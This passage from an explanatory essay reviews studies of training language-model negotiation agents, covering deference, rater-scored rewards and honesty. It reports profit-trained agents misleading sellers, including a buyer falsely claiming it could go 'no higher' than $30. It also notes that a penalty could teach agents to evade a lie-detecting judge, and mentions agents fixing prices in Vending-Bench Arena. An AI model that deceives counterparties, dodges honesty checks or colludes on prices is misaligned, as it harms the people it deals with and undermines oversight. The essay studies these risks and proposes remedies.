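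The buyer's progress in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests that it needed to learn how to bargain as well as to concede less. Some of the early gains could have come from no longer offering the seller nearly everything. But firmness alone then led to deadlock, and the buyer improved further only after learning which offers a seller would consider. Before training, it also missed 27% of the possible deals. Some of those negotiations ended because it had offered too much, but if its only fault had been eagerness to agree, it should have closed nearly all the others.

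If training a model in one kind of bargaining mainly removes a general habit of deference, the model should become firmer in all other kinds too. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, using a 4-billion-parameter model and six tasks, including price haggling, a job interview and scheduling a meeting. They blame assistants' poor bargaining on "transparency, agreeableness, and an eagerness to reach consensus", traits they consider useful in ordinary assistance.

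The training clearly made the agents firmer. Buyers opened below their target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before. A single model that combined the training from all six tasks scored an average of 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. But the benefits carried over mainly between tasks with a similar structure. Training on a broad task with several issues to settle helped with nearly all the others, while training on the most unusual tasks helped with none of the others. The models seem more to have learned particular skills than to have lost a general habit of deferring, although a model might also learn to stop deferring only in situations that resemble its training.

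Training's effect on gullibility is also hard to explain as a general loss of deference. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, buyers trained for profit learned to demand better prices, but when neither side knew the other's limit, they became slightly more willing to believe the seller, by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

Information alone did not make the untrained agents firm. When a Claude Opus 4.7 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the seller kept only 28% of the surplus, though the same model had done far better in TERMS-Bench with similar information. The buyer was another Opus 4.7 agent that could open with an extreme price, and *Used Car Salesbots?* attributes the result to informed agents conceding towards such openings. Those agents may have been deferring to the other side, or responding poorly to an extreme first number.

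A cleaner experiment would train a base model and its assistant version for profit in the same way. If the assistant conceded more at first and needed more training to reach the same prices, the difference would measure how much helpfulness training had added to its tendency to concede. Researchers would first have to teach the base model the negotiation format, preferably with examples that don't show when to concede.

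### Asking raters about the bargain

Training on human preferences might not make agents soft if the raters judge the right thing. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between AI agents and asked them to choose the better one. They then used the choices to set the weights in a score for buyers:

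score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match

Price reduction is the discount the buyer got from the opening price, divided by the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. Match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted. Suppose the buyer's limit is $80, the seller's cost is $40 and the seller opens at $100. Buying exactly the right item scores about 2.2 at $60 and 1.8 at $70, so conceding $10 lowers the buyer's score by 0.4 points.

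The score predicted people's choices better than profit alone did (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The raters cared about getting the right item, but they also favoured buyers who paid less. Unlike raters of ordinary chats, they could see the whole bargain, including what the buyer gained. The problem may therefore be what developers ask raters to judge, rather than the use of raters.

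Oh and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to imitate the buyers in the negotiations that people preferred, and tested it against a seller it hadn't met in training:

| Buyer's task | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 1.325 | 1.332 | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Several products | 0.986 | 1.459 | 65.3% | 93.1% |

With several products, the training improved scores a lot, but mostly because agents closed more deals. If failed negotiations score zero, as seems likely from the figures, the average score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. With one product, where price matters most, the training made almost no difference.

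The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people value in a bargain than about how to make an agent firm. The fine-tuning also trained the model to copy whole conversations, whereas RLHF would have rewarded the model's own attempts. A closer test would run RLHF twice on the same negotiations, first with raters who judge on behalf of the seller's owner and then with raters who judge how pleasant the seller was to deal with. If the model conceded more only after the second run, the cause would be what the raters were asked to judge.

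### Firmness without deception

Training agents for profit can stop them from giving too much away but lead them to mislead people instead. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, another model rated agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest). Training lowered buyers' scores by about 0.35 points and sellers' by up to 0.72, although lying was not part of the reward.

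In one negotiation, the buyer trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues had a limit of $56 for a beauty product. It opened at $10 and later told the seller that it could go "no higher" than $30, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model had opened at $50 and then agreed to pay the full $56. The trained buyer's claim that it could go no higher was false, although many human buyers would say the same thing and the researchers describe the new behaviour as persuasion.

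Training both sides for profit can also reduce their combined gains. When *Used Car Salesbots?* trained one model to play both roles, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Combined gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus, or $5.60 of the $40 in the earlier example. The messages stayed polite and bland even when the prices demanded went beyond what the other side could accept, so a developer who checked only the agent's tone would have missed the change.

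A firm agent does not have to lie, though. It can refuse to reveal its limit, say that it won't pay more than $30 today, or leave. This would score about 2 on the honesty scale. The untrained models scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs, yet they ended up with less than half the surplus. Their dishonesty did not bring them better deals, so developers might be able to remove some of it without making the principal much worse off. GPT-6 Astra's high earnings in Vending-Bench without a single recorded lie also support this.

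*Used Car Salesbots?* recommends careful design of the reward, honesty constraints enforced by a third party, or explicit training against deception before anyone deploys such agents. One simple version would subtract a penalty whenever a judge detects a false statement. A lie then pays only if:

gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a lie gains the agent $8 of a $40 surplus, which is worth 0.2 in reward, and the judge catches half of all lies. The penalty must then be at least 0.4 to make lying unprofitable. The judge needs access to the agent's true limit, which is easy to arrange in training but harder in a real market. A penalty could also train the agent to mislead in ways the judge doesn't detect, such as true statements that leave a false impression.

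A fixed price limit can keep an agent from accepting a price beyond it, but doesn't help the agent bargain within the range it allows. The −1 penalty in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues cut offers above the buyer's limit from 10.35% to 0.10%, and software that blocks such offers could remove the rest. A similar block would have protected the untrained buyer that overpaid the profit-trained seller.

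Neither remedy would stop agents from fixing prices, as they did in Vending-Bench Arena, because they can fix prices without lying to customers or selling below cost. Developers who train agents for profit would need a separate rule against collusion.
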